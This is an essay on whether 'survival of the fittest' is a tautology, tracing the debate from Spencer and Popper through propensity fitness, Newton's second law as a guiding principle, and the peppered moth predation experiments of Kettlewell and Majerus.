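# Natural selection as a schema, and what arguments about the evolution of AI must add to it

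## The charge that "the fittest survive" is true by definition

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more or less common in a population because the organisms that have them differ in how well they survive and reproduce. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the idea in 1858, and it let biologists explain why living things suit their surroundings without supposing that anyone designed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives one of Darwin's examples. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and so avoid starving. They raise more cubs, the cubs inherit the long legs, and after enough generations the trait spreads from a few animals to the whole population.

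People often summarize natural selection as "the survival of the fittest", and they apply the slogan to firms, ideas and, lately, competing AI systems as well as to wolves. Critics have long objected that the slogan is empty because "the fittest" just means whatever survives. If they are right, the slogan alone supports no conclusion about wolves, firms or AI systems.

### What natural selection requires

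The best-known list of conditions for natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, and Godfrey-Smith (2014) explains these "Lewontin conditions" in *Evolution and Natural Selection*. Individuals must vary. The variation must be partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. And different variants must leave different numbers of offspring. Lewontin left out genes, any "battle for life" and any requirement that new variation arise at random, so the list looks as if it could cover things other than organisms.

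He also held that the three conditions are together enough for evolution, which is slightly too strong. Suppose there are four animals that reproduce without mating, two large and two small. One large animal has a large and a small offspring, and the other has one large offspring. One small animal has one small offspring, and the other has none. Size varies, offspring mostly take after their parents, and the large animals have out-reproduced the small ones three to one. But the next generation again has two large animals and two small ones, because the large animal's small offspring exactly cancels the effect of the difference in reproduction. Godfrey-Smith uses a similar case, adapted from one by the philosopher of biology Robert Brandon.

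In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry *Natural Selection*, Brandon raises a different problem, with the wording of the third condition. Some writers state that condition only as the claim that variants reproduce at different rates, whatever the reason. Brandon argues that this is too weak to express Darwin's causal theory, and he credits Darwin and Lewontin with having seen this, though many later commentators have not. He describes two genotypes of a plant that grow equally well in the same soil. By chance, more seeds of one land on ground full of lead, which stunts any plant that grows there. The other genotype produces more seeds, but not because of any difference between the plants, and a second scattering of seeds could reverse the result. Biologists call this kind of change drift. On Brandon's account, selection requires that the variants differ in their own capacity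 to survive and reproduce in a common environment, and that this difference cause the difference in offspring.

### The charge and its history

Biologists often use "fitness" for the number of descendants or copies that a variant in fact leaves. Call this actual fitness. The charge of emptiness then takes a few lines:

1. The central claim of the theory of natural selection is that fitter organisms leave more offspring than less fit ones.
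2. "Fitter" means "leaves more offspring".
3. So the central claim amounts to this: organisms that leave more offspring leave more offspring.
4. That sentence is true whatever happens in nature, so it explains nothing and no observation could count against it.

The charge is that biologists explain the spread of long-legged wolves by saying they were fitter, but know they were fitter only because they spread. This is usually called "the tautology problem", because logicians call a sentence a tautology if it is true by virtue of its form or its definitions. The charge's premise about what "fittest" means can be found in biologists' own writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* quotes the biologist C. H. Waddington, who in 1968 described the fittest individuals as those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation".

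The English philosopher Herbert Spencer coined the slogan "survival of the fittest" in 1864. Darwin adopted it in later editions of *On the Origin of Species*, calling it "more accurate" than his own term (quoted in The Nature Institute's *Dogma and Doubt*). In *The tautology problem*, Wilkins (2009) found no version of the objection before 1958, when Sinnott, Dunn and Dobzhansky wrote in a genetics textbook that the fittest is "nothing more remarkable" than the producer of the most children and grandchildren. They meant no criticism. On Wilkins's reading, they wanted to strip the word of the moral prestige that Nazi and other political writers had given it. A year later, Michael Lerner wrote that anyone who explains evolution by saying that the fittest have the most offspring begs the question. But a reader who commented under Wilkins's post cited Wallace, who in 1873 was already arguing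 against critics who called natural selection a "mere truism", and who by 1913 had come to say much the same himself. If those citations are accurate, the objection is about eighty-five years older than Wilkins supposed.

The charge became famous through Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. In 1974 Popper wrote that Darwinism was not a testable theory but a "metaphysical research programme", meaning a framework that gives researchers good problems and some idea of what a solution should look like. Four years later he took part of this back. In a passage reprinted by the National Center for Science Education, he wrote that he had described the theory as "almost tautological" but had changed his mind about its "testability and logical status". He argued that one can formulate the theory so that it is far from tautological,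 and that in this form it is testable and even has exceptions.

The retraction was only partial. In the longer extract that Matt (2010) posted in *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution*, Popper adds that he still thinks natural selection works as a research programme. Later writers sometimes report only the retraction or only this remaining view. The encyclopedia's *Fitness* entry, for instance, attributes to "the later Popper" the view that natural selection is respectable but untestable, which fits his 1974 position much better than his 1978 one.

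Between those two dates the journalist Tom Bethell brought the charge to general readers. In "Darwin's Mistake" (*Harper's Magazine*, 1976), he argued that biologists had no criterion of fitness apart from survival itself, and that Darwin's theory was therefore about to collapse. The worry also appeared in a scientific journal. Wilkins's later post *Tautology 3: The Problem Spreads* lists a paper by Robert Peters in *The American Naturalist* from the same year, "Tautology in Evolution and Ecology", and a reply there by the botanist G. Ledyard Stebbins.

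The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould answered Bethell in *Natural History* with "Darwin's Untimely Burial". He agreed that the theory needs a criterion of fitness independent of survival, but said it has one. When an environment changes, some traits are better designs for the new conditions, and an engineer could in principle identify them before anyone counts descendants. For example, the climate turned cold before the woolly mammoth had its shaggy coat. Someone who knew about the cold, and knew that hair keeps animals warm, would have had reason to expect shaggier mammoths before seeing which ones survived.

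Gould is right about the mammoth, but his engineer's criterion works one case at a time and is hard to turn into a general definition of fitness. Under such a definition, one organism is fitter than another if its traits more fully solve the "design problems" of its environment, in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's wording. The encyclopedia's *Fitness* entry objects that nobody can list all these problems or put them on one scale, and that a problem seems to count as a design problem only because solving it helps an organism leave descendants.

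### Brandon's principle and the unlucky twin

Philosophers wanted something more general, and in the late 1970s Brandon, and independently Susan Mills and John Beatty, proposed what most of their colleagues came to accept. The proposal starts from a more careful statement than Spencer's. Brandon's principle of natural selection is roughly that if one organism is better adapted than another to a given environment, it will probably have greater reproductive success there. For our purposes, this means that variants better suited to an environment will probably leave more descendants or copies there. Brandon's word "probably" allows for accidents. We still have to explain "better adapted" without mentioning how many offspring any organism actually had.

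Michael Scriven gave the standard example in 1959. Identical twins are standing in a forest when lightning kills one of them before he has children. The other walks away and raises a family. If fitness is defined as actual survival and reproduction, the survivor was fitter. That seems wrong, because the twins differed only in luck and not in any trait that could have helped.

Brandon, Mills and Beatty therefore defined fitness as a propensity, meaning a tendency that something has whether or not it ever shows. A fair coin tends to land heads half the time even if it comes up tails on every toss. Similarly, an organism can tend to leave a certain number of offspring and, through bad luck, leave none. Its expected fitness is the average of the possible numbers, each weighted by its probability, so an organism with an even chance of leaving ten offspring or none has an expected fitness of five.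 On this view the twins had the same expected fitness. It is also no longer true by definition that the fitter organism leaves more offspring, because the number an organism tends to leave can differ from the number it does leave.

Sober (2020) argues in *Fitness and the Twins* that the theory doesn't need a verdict on the twins, because natural selection is about the fitness of traits rather than of particular individuals. Godfrey-Smith goes further and treats propensities as optional. He points out that biologists agree on the whole causal sequence: a trait helps its bearers in some environment, they tend to do better, they in fact leave more offspring, and the population changes. Biologists disagree only about which stage to call "fitness", so reserving the word for actual fitness doesn't change the theory.

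### Why the fitter type usually increases, but not always

An example shows how far tendency and outcome can diverge. A hypothetical population has 10 members, five of each of two types. Members of the fitter type have an expected fitness of 1.1 offspring, and members of the other type 1.0. Each individual's actual number of offspring varies by chance around that average, following a Poisson distribution, a common assumption for such counts.

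The five fitter individuals will leave a total of 5.5 offspring on average, against 5.0 for their rivals. But chance typically shifts the difference between the two totals by about 3.2, more than six times the advantage. The fitter type therefore leaves more offspring than its rival in 50 percent of generations, the same number in 12 percent and fewer in 38 percent.

In a population of 10,000, again split evenly, the expected totals are 5,500 and 5,000. The advantage has grown a thousandfold, to 500, but the typical swing has grown only with the square root of the population, to about 102. The fitter type now fails to come out ahead about once in two million generations. Brandon's entry gives the textbook rule of thumb that selection tends to dominate drift when 4*Ns* is large, where *N* is the effective population size and *s* is the strength of selection. With *s* at about 0.1, 4*Ns* is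 4 in the small population and 4,000 in the large one.

Chance also matters over the long run, and a large population protects a better variant from it only once that variant is common. In the Moran model, a standard model in which one individual reproduces and one dies at each step, a type with a 10 percent advantage that starts as half of a population of 10 eventually takes over in about 62 percent of cases. Starting as half of a population of 10,000, it almost always takes over. But if it starts as a single individual among the 10,000, it dies out in 10 out of 11 cases.

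### What the propensity reply leaves open

All of that arithmetic can be done without looking at an organism, and this is where the propensity reply falls short. Some early versions defined "*x* is fitter than *y*" as "*x* has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring than *y*". With that definition, the principle becomes "if *x* will probably leave more offspring than *y*, then *x* will probably leave more offspring than *y*", which is still circular.

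Defining fitness as an expected number of offspring is only a limited improvement. The principle then resembles the claim that a coin weighted toward heads will probably land heads more often than tails in a long run of tosses. This is close to a truth of probability, but not quite one, because averages can mislead. An organism with a one-in-ten chance of 20 offspring and otherwise none has an average of two, but nine times out of ten it has fewer than a rival that always has exactly one. Thinking about such cases still doesn't show what wolves need. Byerly (1986) makes a similar complaint in *Fitness as a Function*. He separates a type's rate of increase, its propensity to reproduce and the adaptive properties of its members, and he thinks the propensity reply leaves out the empirical content, which lies in how those properties affect the rate of increase.

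Attempts to perfect the definition run into the same wall from another side. Suppose organism *a* has two offspring every year, while *b* alternates between one and three. Both average two. After ten years of this *a*'s line has multiplied 1,024 times and *b*'s only 243 times. (The encyclopedia's *Fitness* entry, which takes the example from Brandon, gives 512 for *a*, but that is the figure after nine.) So variability can count against a type, and Brandon amended his formula for the expected fitness of an organism *O* in an environment *E* to allow for it:

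$$A^*(O,E) = \sum_i P(Q_i)\,Q_i - f(E,\sigma^2)$$

The sum is the ordinary average of the possible offspring numbers $Q_i$, and $f$ is a correction for their variance, $\sigma^2$. Brandon held that no one can write down $f$ in general. It is a "dummy function" that a biologist can fill in only after learning the details of the case. In some circumstances a higher variance even helps.

Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey offered a definition in 2013 without such a blank. They measure an organism's fitness by the long-run growth rate of all the lines of descent it might found, weighted by their probabilities. By this measure, an organism certain to have one offspring per generation is fitter than one with an even chance of none or two, because the second organism's lines almost surely die out eventually. The definition is an improvement, but it too takes the probabilities as given, so we can't learn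 from the formula alone whether long legs help a wolf.

One way to estimate the probabilities is from past counts. Suppose earlier generations suggest that two types reproduce in a ratio of 7 to 3, and this year they reproduce equally. Either the fitter type had bad luck or the 7 to 3 estimate was wrong. More past counts will not settle it, because those may have been luck as well. The *Fitness* entry concludes that a biologist needs some access to fitness other than a census. In practice, that means knowing what the trait does for its bearers in that environment. Gould's engineer is needed for this, because the principle connects success with being better suited but doesn't identify which types are better suited.

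Natural selection can be tested even if "the fittest survive" is true by definition. Bethell mistakenly thought something close to the opposite. A theory can contain an uninformative sentence alongside many claims that might be false. In football, the rule that the side with more goals wins is useless to a coach, but anyone can test whether a particular way of defending leads to fewer goals conceded. Darwin's theory holds that variation keeps arising, that offspring inherit some of it, and that small advantages accumulate into structures as intricate as the eye. If cubs had turned out not to resemble their parents at all, his account of the wolves would have been wrong, whatever "fittest" means. A statement that is true by definition can also help explain what happens. Elliott Sober allows that the principle may be a necessary truth and still gives it a part in causal explanations of what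 evolved.

Brandon drew a different conclusion from the blank in his own formula, which leads to what can be called the schema reply. Those who give this reply grant that the principle of natural selection, which is often compared with Newton's second law, has little or no testable content by itself. They treat it as a schema, a general form of statement that researchers can test only after filling its blanks with specific claims. The testable content comes from trait-advantage hypotheses. Each is a claim that a trait makes its bearers spread more than its rivals, with the rivals, environment and causal route all specified, and any such claim can be false.

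## How a schema gains testable content in mechanics and in a moth population

Philosophers compare the principle of natural selection with Newton's second law because mechanics is about as testable as a science can be, yet its central law also seems to lack testable content. The law is *F* = *ma*, where *F* is the total force on a body, *m* is its mass and *a* is its acceleration. Suppose a ball rolling across a table swerves left. A physicist can measure its acceleration, multiply that by its mass and call the result "the force", which makes the law true. She could have done the same if the ball had swerved right or stopped, because every possible motion fits the law while *F* is unspecified.

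### A spring with the wrong period

Physicists give the second law content by adding special laws about particular kinds of force. The special law for a spring is *F* = −*kx*, where *x* is the distance from the resting position and *k* is the stiffness of the spring. The minus sign means that the force always points back toward rest. Putting this force into the second law gives

$$m\,\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -kx$$

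A weight that obeys this equation swings back and forth forever, and each full swing takes a time

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{m}{k}}$$

For a mass of 1 kilogram and a stiffness of 4 newtons per meter, the predicted period is π seconds, or about 3.14 seconds, which a measurement could show to be wrong.

Suppose someone times the weight and gets 4 seconds. At least one of the assumptions behind the calculation must be false, and logic alone can't determine which. But no physicist would start by doubting *F* = *ma*. A period of 4 seconds would fit a stiffness of 2.47, so perhaps the manufacturer mislabeled the spring. Hanging a 100-gram weight from the spring would test this without any timing, because the weight will stretch it by about 25 centimeters if *k* is 4 and by about 40 if *k* is 2.47.

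If the stiffness turns out to be right, another assumption could be wrong. The spring's pull may not grow in proportion to the stretch, in which case large and small swings will take different times. Friction may also be slowing the weight down. But ordinary drag strong enough to lengthen the period to 4 seconds would also visibly shrink the swing, to less than 1 percent of its size within a single cycle.

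Physicists doubt the second law last because they use it in many other calculations that come out right, and because without it they would not know what to look for next. They can check each of the other possible sources of error separately, so doubting the law last is not mere stubbornness.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers went through the same steps with the planet Uranus. By the 1840s it had strayed from the path they had calculated from *F* = *ma* and Newton's law of gravitation. The calculation also needed an auxiliary premise, a further factual claim besides the schema, that astronomers knew of every large body pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept both laws and rejected this premise. Each worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed the Berlin telescope at the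 place Le Verrier had named and found Neptune within about a degree of it.

Mercury's orbit also departed from prediction. The point where it comes closest to the Sun shifts slowly, and in 1859 Le Verrier showed that the pull of the known planets left about 38 arcseconds of this shift per century unexplained. (The modern figure is 43, and an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.) He tried the remedy that had worked before and proposed unseen matter closer to the Sun, possibly a planet, which astronomers soon named Vulcan. Several people reported seeing it, but none of the sightings held up, and decades of searching, much of it during eclipses, found nothing. In 1894 Asaph Hall tried changing the special law instead. He pointed out that the discrepancy would vanish if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 rather than 2. In 1915 Albert Einstein derived the missing 43 arcseconds,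 without an extra planet or an adjusted exponent, from general relativity, a theory in which gravity isn't a force in Newton's sense.

Scientists can give up a law like *F* = *ma*, at least as the fundamental account of how planets move, but not because of one stray measurement. They did so only after half a century of failing to specify a force that explained Mercury's orbit and survived checking, and after a rival theory did better. Vulcan was a respectable idea when Le Verrier proposed it because astronomers could look for the planet. An astronomer who attributed Mercury's motion only to "some unknown force" could have kept Newton's law whatever anyone observed, but would have learned nothing.

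### Guiding principles

The philosopher C. Ulises Moulines calls laws that work this way guiding principles. Researchers use these very general laws to find out what kind of specific law to look for, and do not test them directly. *Hay lo que queda* (Ginnobili, 2007) explains the idea and applies it to natural selection.

Moulines started from Ernest Nagel's observation that, under the second law, there are some forces that add up to mass times acceleration, but the law doesn't specify how many or what kind. Failing to find something can't refute the claim that it exists somewhere in an endless domain. Moulines thought the second law was even harder to refute, because its defenders can add new *kinds* of force as well as new forces. He therefore called it "empirically unrestricted", but he did not mean that it was empty like "all bachelors are unmarried". Physicists found the laws of springs,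 friction and gravity by trying to fill in *F*, while no one ever discovered anything by trying to fill in the details of the sentence about bachelors.

Ginnobili thinks "fitness" works like "force". In any particular case, a biologist has to replace it with something definite, such as the ability to survive, produce many eggs, scatter seeds or attract mates. A biologist who thinks a male bird's long tail makes him fitter by attracting females can test experimentally whether females prefer long tails. If the tail also attracts predators, the biologist has to combine the two effects, much as an engineer combines gravity and air resistance for a falling body. Ginnobili treats selection by mate choice as one way to specify fitness, whereas Popper suspected that Darwin had introduced it to rescue his theory from awkward cases.

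If biologists may fill the blank however they like, they might be able to explain anything. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy complained in 1969 that one can always invent an extra hypothesis to make selection fit the case at hand, and Gould later made much the same complaint about colleagues who made up an adaptive story for every trait. Ginnobili admits that people can do this, but he distinguishes trivial from non-trivial ways of applying a guiding principle, following another philosopher of science, C. C. Carman. Inventing a force just to make the equation balance is a trivial application, while appealing to air resistance is non-trivial because someone can measure air resistance without watching this particular body fall.

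Carman's example of a theory that fails this test is Ptolemy's astronomy, at least if astronomers read it only as a device for calculating positions. Ptolemy built the paths of the planets out of circles moving on circles, and enough circles can provably reproduce any continuous, bounded and periodic path. Since the theory had no special laws about which circles there should be, an astronomer couldn't tell whether circles that matched a planet's path were a discovery or had just been adjusted to fit. Mechanics does better because some attempts to apply it fail however hard physicists try, and Ginnobili mentions Mercury's orbit as one. He thinks natural selection also does better than Ptolemy's astronomy, because we can check whether birds eat more butterflies of one color than of another.

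I think he is right about the theory, but his distinction is more useful for judging particular explanations. A theory can have hundreds of well-tested applications, and the next explanation that invokes it can still have as little testable content as an appeal to an unknown force acting on Mercury.

Brandon (1997), in *Does Biology Have Laws?*, reaches a similar practical conclusion by a different route. He treats the principle of natural selection as part of probability theory, so biologists can test only its instances, such as a claim about one trait in one population. According to Ginnobili, Brandon had already argued in 1990 that the schema is not refuted when an instance fails its test. Wilkins agrees in Evolving Thoughts' *Tautology 6* (2009), where he calls explanations by natural selection "promissory notes" until someone fills in the organisms and the data. Sometimes those details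 show that the explanation is wrong. The trait may be drifting, or it may be spreading only because its gene is linked to another gene that selection favors.

Brandon also warns against assuming that a result from one population or environment holds in another. The strength of selection changes with both, so biologists have to keep remeasuring it. In this respect it is more like the stiffness of a particular spring than like Planck's constant, which physicists need to measure accurately only once.

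### The moth that turned black

The peppered moth, *Biston betularia*, flies at night and rests on trees during the day. Its original form in Britain is pale with black speckles, but there are also black and intermediate forms. In 1848 someone recorded a black one in Manchester, and by 1895 about 98 percent of those in the city were black. A single gene determines whether a moth is dark or pale, and one copy of the dark version makes it dark. The geneticists van't Hof, Campagne and colleagues traced the dark version to a piece of DNA that had jumped into the gene. They found it in 105 of 110 dark moths and in none of 283 pale ones, according to Society for Science's *How a moth went to the dark side*, and calculated that the jump happened in about 1819.

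In 1896 the naturalist J. W. Tutt proposed a reason for the change. Factory smoke had killed the pale lichens on tree bark and covered the bark with soot, so he suggested that birds would find pale moths more easily than dark ones. This trait-advantage hypothesis implies that pale moths should gain the advantage if the air becomes clean again. Britain passed clean-air laws in the 1950s, and on the Wirral peninsula near Liverpool the dark form fell from about 90 percent of the population in 1970 to under 20 percent in 1995. The dark form declined similarly in a population near Detroit. Dark forms of many other British moths also rose with coal pollution and fell after the 1970s. In *Genetic convergence of industrial melanism in three geometrid moths* (2019), van't Hof, Reynolds and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that birds were hunting all of them by sight.

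These trends fit Tutt's hypothesis, but they don't show that birds were responsible. In 1924 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that the dark moths would have needed an advantage of about 30 percent, as Kettlewell (1955) reports in *Selection Experiments on Industrial Melanism in the Lepidoptera*. Haldane assumed that they rose from 1 percent or less of Manchester's population in 1848 to 99 percent or more in 1898. His calculation is like inferring the force from the ball's swerve. He would have got the same number if the real cause had been a disease of pale moths or hardier dark caterpillars.

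### Kettlewell's experiments

Bernard Kettlewell, who worked at Oxford, wanted to know whether birds were eating the moths at all. In more than 25 years of asking, he had found nobody in Britain who had seen a bird catch a moth sitting still on a matching background.

He first assessed how visible the moths were to people. He put each moth on a tree, judged from two yards away whether it was conspicuous, and then graded it by the distance at which it disappeared or came into view. On oaks in a polluted wood near Birmingham, 358 of 366 dark moths were inconspicuous, but only 17 of 154 pale ones were. On the lichen-covered trees and rocks of the Devon coast, all 45 pale moths were inconspicuous, but only 4 of 83 dark ones were.

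Birds might not see what people see, so he released moths into an aviary with a pair of great tits. In one trial the birds took all 8 of the conspicuous moths within 40 minutes, but only 4 of the 9 inconspicuous ones.

In 1953 Kettlewell went back to the Birmingham wood and released 447 dark and 137 pale males, each marked with a small dot of paint on its underside, where birds would not see it. His traps recovered 27.5 percent of the dark moths and 13 percent of the pale ones. He then considered causes other than birds. If dark moths were simply more attracted to light, his light traps should have caught a higher proportion of them than the traps he baited with females, but the proportions were almost the same. Pale moths did not die noticeably sooner in the laboratory. They also did not seem to wander farther, since traps 200 yards or more outside the release area caught the two forms in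 the same proportions as nearby traps. He and his helpers also watched a robin and a hedge sparrow pick moths off the trunks, usually taking the conspicuous ones first.

Two years later he ran the experiment in both kinds of wood. Near Birmingham he recaptured 52.3 percent of the dark moths and 25 percent of the pale ones. In an unpolluted wood in Dorset he recaptured 6.3 percent of the dark moths and 12.5 percent of the pale ones. The Dorset result is especially useful because Kettlewell's mentor, E. B. Ford, believed that dark moths were also physically hardier. Hardiness might help explain why they did well near Birmingham, but not why they did badly in Dorset.

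Kettlewell was less careful in replying to J. W. Heslop Harrison, who had watched up to 300 moths of another species every day on walls near Newcastle. Hardly any had disappeared, and Heslop Harrison concluded that selection was negligible. Kettlewell answered that both forms were well hidden on those walls, which anyone could check. But he added that even a tiny advantage will eventually spread a gene. That is true in theory, at least in a large population, but it is a dangerous defense because if the advantage may be too small to detect, no count of surviving moths can be evidence against selection.

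### The critics and Majerus's reply

Later biologists found weaknesses in this work. Kettlewell had put his moths on tree trunks in daylight, where they might not have settled by choice, and had released so many that birds may have learned to look for them. Some of his moths came from laboratories or from other parts of the country. Other researchers had pinned or glued dead moths to trees. Rival explanations included migration and physical differences between the forms. In 1998 the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne wrote in *Nature* that biologists should for now stop using the moth as a well-understood example of natural selection. In 2002 the journalist Judith Hooper accused Kettlewell of fraud and suggested that bats might be the important predators.

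Opponents of evolution made good use of all this, but the biologists' criticisms were about how Kettlewell and others had filled the blanks in the principle of natural selection, and whether the tests had been fair, rather than about the principle itself.

Michael Majerus, a Cambridge geneticist whose own book had discussed many of these weaknesses, designed a new experiment to address them. He died in 2009 before publishing it, and Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012), in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*, analyzed the results from the slides of a talk he had given. Majerus had started with two of the simpler objections. Bats offered live moths at night ate 211 pale and 208 dark ones, showing no preference. He also climbed trees to see where wild moths rest. Of the 135 he found, 52 percent were on side branches, 35 percent on trunks and 13 percent among twigs, so trunks were a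 natural resting place, though not the most common one.

The main experiment ran from 2002 to 2007 in a one-hectare garden near Cambridge, where the air was clean. Each night Majerus put one moth into each of 12 netting sleeves around branches he had picked at random from about 100. The moths chose their own resting places in the dark. Before dawn he removed the sleeves, along with any moths resting on the netting, and noted where the others sat. If a moth was gone four hours after sunrise, he counted it as eaten, because peppered moths rarely fly by day. He kept the density below 10 moths per hectare per night and released the two forms in roughly the proportions found locally the year before.

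Over the six years he released 4,864 moths:

| Form | Released | Eaten | Share eaten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pale | 4,522 | 963 | 21.3% |
| Dark | 342 | 100 | 29.2% |

If birds had taken both forms at the same rate, they would have eaten about 75 dark moths instead of 100. The result therefore depends on only roughly 25 extra deaths, but the dark moths did worse in five of the six years, and the exception was 2006, when Majerus released only 34 of them. After allowing for differences between years, Cook and colleagues estimate a selection coefficient of 0.091 per day, which means a dark moth's chance of surviving the day was about 91 percent of a pale moth's. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 84 to 97 percent, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

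The experiment has other limits. It took place in a single garden, and Majerus saw birds eat only about a quarter of the moths that vanished. His detailed notes on resting places seem to have been lost. Still, he had removed the main faults that critics found in Kettlewell's method, and the birds again took more of the moths that stood out. Coyne was satisfied, and titled his 2012 post on Why Evolution Is True *The peppered moth story is solid*.

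Until recently nobody had measured how well the moths were hidden from birds, which can see ultraviolet light. Walton and Stevens (2018), in *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value*, used a model of bird vision to compare photographs of museum moths with photographs of bark. They measured each mismatch in "just noticeable differences", where a value near 1 means a bird could hardly tell the two apart. For brightness, the pale moths scored 1.8 against lichen and 8.6 against bare bark, while the dark moths scored 6.6 and 3.1.

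They then pinned 500 artificial moths, with paper wings and pastry bodies, to lichen-covered trees. After 48 hours the estimated survival rate was 64 percent for the pale models and 43 percent for the dark ones, so the pale models were about one and a half times as likely to survive. The difference is 21 percentage points, though the paper calls it a 21 percent advantage. Walton and Stevens did not test soot-covered bark, so their evidence is stronger for the fall of the dark form than for its rise.

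### One generation of moths

Biologists often use a short formula to work out how selection changes a population from one generation to the next:

$$p' = \frac{p\,w}{\bar{w}}$$

Here *p* is the share of dark moths now, *p′* is their share in the next generation, *w* is their average reproductive success, and $\bar{w}$ is the average for the whole population. Only relative success matters, so we can set the pale moths' value at 1.

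In 2001 about 12 percent of the moths near Cambridge were dark. Cook and colleagues put the disadvantage implied by the decline of the dark form at 10 to 20 percent per generation, so let us take the middle value and set *w* at 0.85. The average for the population is then 0.12 × 0.85 + 0.88 × 1 = 0.982, and the dark share in the next generation is

$$p' = \frac{0.12 \times 0.85}{0.982} \approx 0.104$$

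Peppered moths breed once a year, so this is a prediction of 10.4 percent for 2002. The figure from the traps was 10 percent.

Over a longer period the fit is worse. After six generations the formula gives 4.9 percent, but by 2007 the dark share was only about 1 percent. A fall that steep would need a *w* of about 0.65. Bird predation might still explain it, since a daily survival ratio of 0.909 comes to 0.68 after four days, and wild moths live for several days. But moths can breed before then, which would weaken the effect. Moths flying in from places with fewer dark ones could also have sped up the decline, and a few more or fewer dark moths in the traps would change the final figure considerably. The calculation also assumes that the two forms breed true, which they don't, but this makes little difference while dark moths are rare.

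The formula is itself a schema, because it fits any change if we can choose *w* freely. If the dark moths had risen from 12 percent to 50 percent in a single year, we could have set *w* at 7.3. Someone who calculates a fitness of 0.65 from the decline and then uses it to explain the decline is reasoning in a circle. Majerus avoided this by estimating the dark moths' disadvantage from what he saw happen to them in the garden, without counting the next generation. The physicist does the same when she hangs a known weight on the spring.

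His estimate still needs an auxiliary premise, because birds affect only the adult stage. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brandon imagines a polluted wood where dark adults survive twice as well as pale ones, while pale caterpillars survive twice as well as dark ones. The two effects cancel, so neither form gains on the other. A biologist who looked only at how birds choose between adult moths would wrongly predict that the dark form would spread.

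Several results would have counted against the bird hypothesis. The birds in Majerus's garden could have taken equal shares of the two forms, or more of the pale one. Kettlewell could have recaptured more dark moths in Dorset, as he did near Birmingham. The dark form could have kept spreading after the lichens came back. Biologists would then have looked for another cause, such as migration or hardiness, and kept the principle of natural selection.

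Biologists don't have to use the principle every time, however. Brandon points out that researchers who study molecular evolution start by assuming drift, and look for selection only when the data depart from what drift would produce. If selection explanations kept failing tests for one trait after another, biologists could stop using the principle as a guide without having refuted it.

The two cases compare as follows:

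| | Weight on a spring | Moths in a clean wood |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Total force equals mass times acceleration | Variants better suited to an environment will probably leave more descendants there |
| Blank to fill | Which forces act, and how strongly | Which variants are better suited, and why |
| Specific claim | *F* = −*kx*, with *k* = 4 N/m | Birds eat a larger share of dark moths than of pale ones because dark moths stand out |
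| Auxiliary premises | The mass is 1 kg and friction is slight | Color is heritable, and no other stage of life cancels the birds' effect |
| Prediction | A period of 3.14 seconds | The dark form becomes rarer |
| Independent check | Hang a known weight and measure the stretch | Release both forms and count the ones birds take |
| Result against the claim | A 4-second period when stiffness, mass and friction all check out | Birds take equal shares, or more of the pale form |
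| Usual response | Keep the schema and look for another force | Keep the schema and look for another cause |

### What a trait-advantage hypothesis must state

The moth research took more than a century, partly because people kept discovering that they had left something vague. A hypothesis of this kind needs to state eight things:

1. The trait. "Dark wings" will do, but "better adapted" won't, because it merely repeats the principle.
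2. The rivals. Dark moths have an advantage over something in particular. In Kettlewell's 1953 experiment the recapture rate for the intermediate form was 17.4 percent, so a moth of that form did better than a pale one and worse than a dark one.
3. The population. Majerus's figures come from moths near Cambridge, and Brandon's warning about remeasuring applies to any other group.
4. The environment. The same wings helped near Birmingham and were a handicap in Dorset.
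5. What is copied. Here it is a version of a gene. If the moths had been dark only because soot stuck to their wings, birds could have eaten pale ones for a hundred years without making the next generation any darker.
6. The causal route. Dark color can help a moth in other ways, and *The genetics and evolution of moth melanism* lists temperature control and resistance to ultraviolet light among them. Only the route through birds and bark gives us a reason to expect a reversal when the air clears.
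7. The expected difference, including its direction and rough size. Without a size, anyone can answer a failed test as Kettlewell answered Heslop Harrison, by saying that the advantage was too small to notice.
8. The result that would count against it. Researchers should settle this before they collect the data, since it is easy to find an excuse for a disappointing result afterward. For Majerus's garden, it would have been enough that birds took the same share of each form in a sample large enough to reveal the expected difference.

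## The objection that no general truths connect traits with fitness

Newton's law of gravitation covers both a falling apple and the orbit of Uranus, and physicists can usually fill in *F* from a short list of such laws. Biologists have no comparable list for fitness. Dark wings helped moths near Birmingham and harmed them in Dorset, and neither fact is much use for studying dandelions. Several philosophers have concluded that the comparison with mechanics fails at this point. If biologists have to fill in the principle of natural selection from scratch for each case, they may not need the principle at all.

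### Shimony's argument that the principle is idle

The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony argued in 1989 that the theory of natural selection has no first principle and doesn't need one. He thought that any proposed principle consists entirely of two claims, one about the sources of fitness (whatever makes a variant good at surviving and reproducing in some situation) and one about its consequences (how the variant's numbers then change over the generations).

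In the case of the peppered moth, the sources are sooty bark, dead lichens and birds that hunt by sight. These are facts about one region and period, and the general laws behind them come from fields such as optics and chemistry. The consequences, such as the share of dark moths in the next generation, can be calculated. A biologist who knows these facts and can do this calculation has explained why the share changes, and citing the principle of natural selection adds nothing. Shimony allowed that there may be generalizations about selection, but he thought they would all derive from something else.

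Defenders of the schema reply can accept most of this, because they already grant that the principle has little content of its own. But Shimony was asking which premises a finished explanation needs, and a guiding principle is useful earlier, when researchers don't yet know about the birds and have to decide what to look for. This defense is modest, since it keeps the principle as a guide to research but gives it up as a premise.

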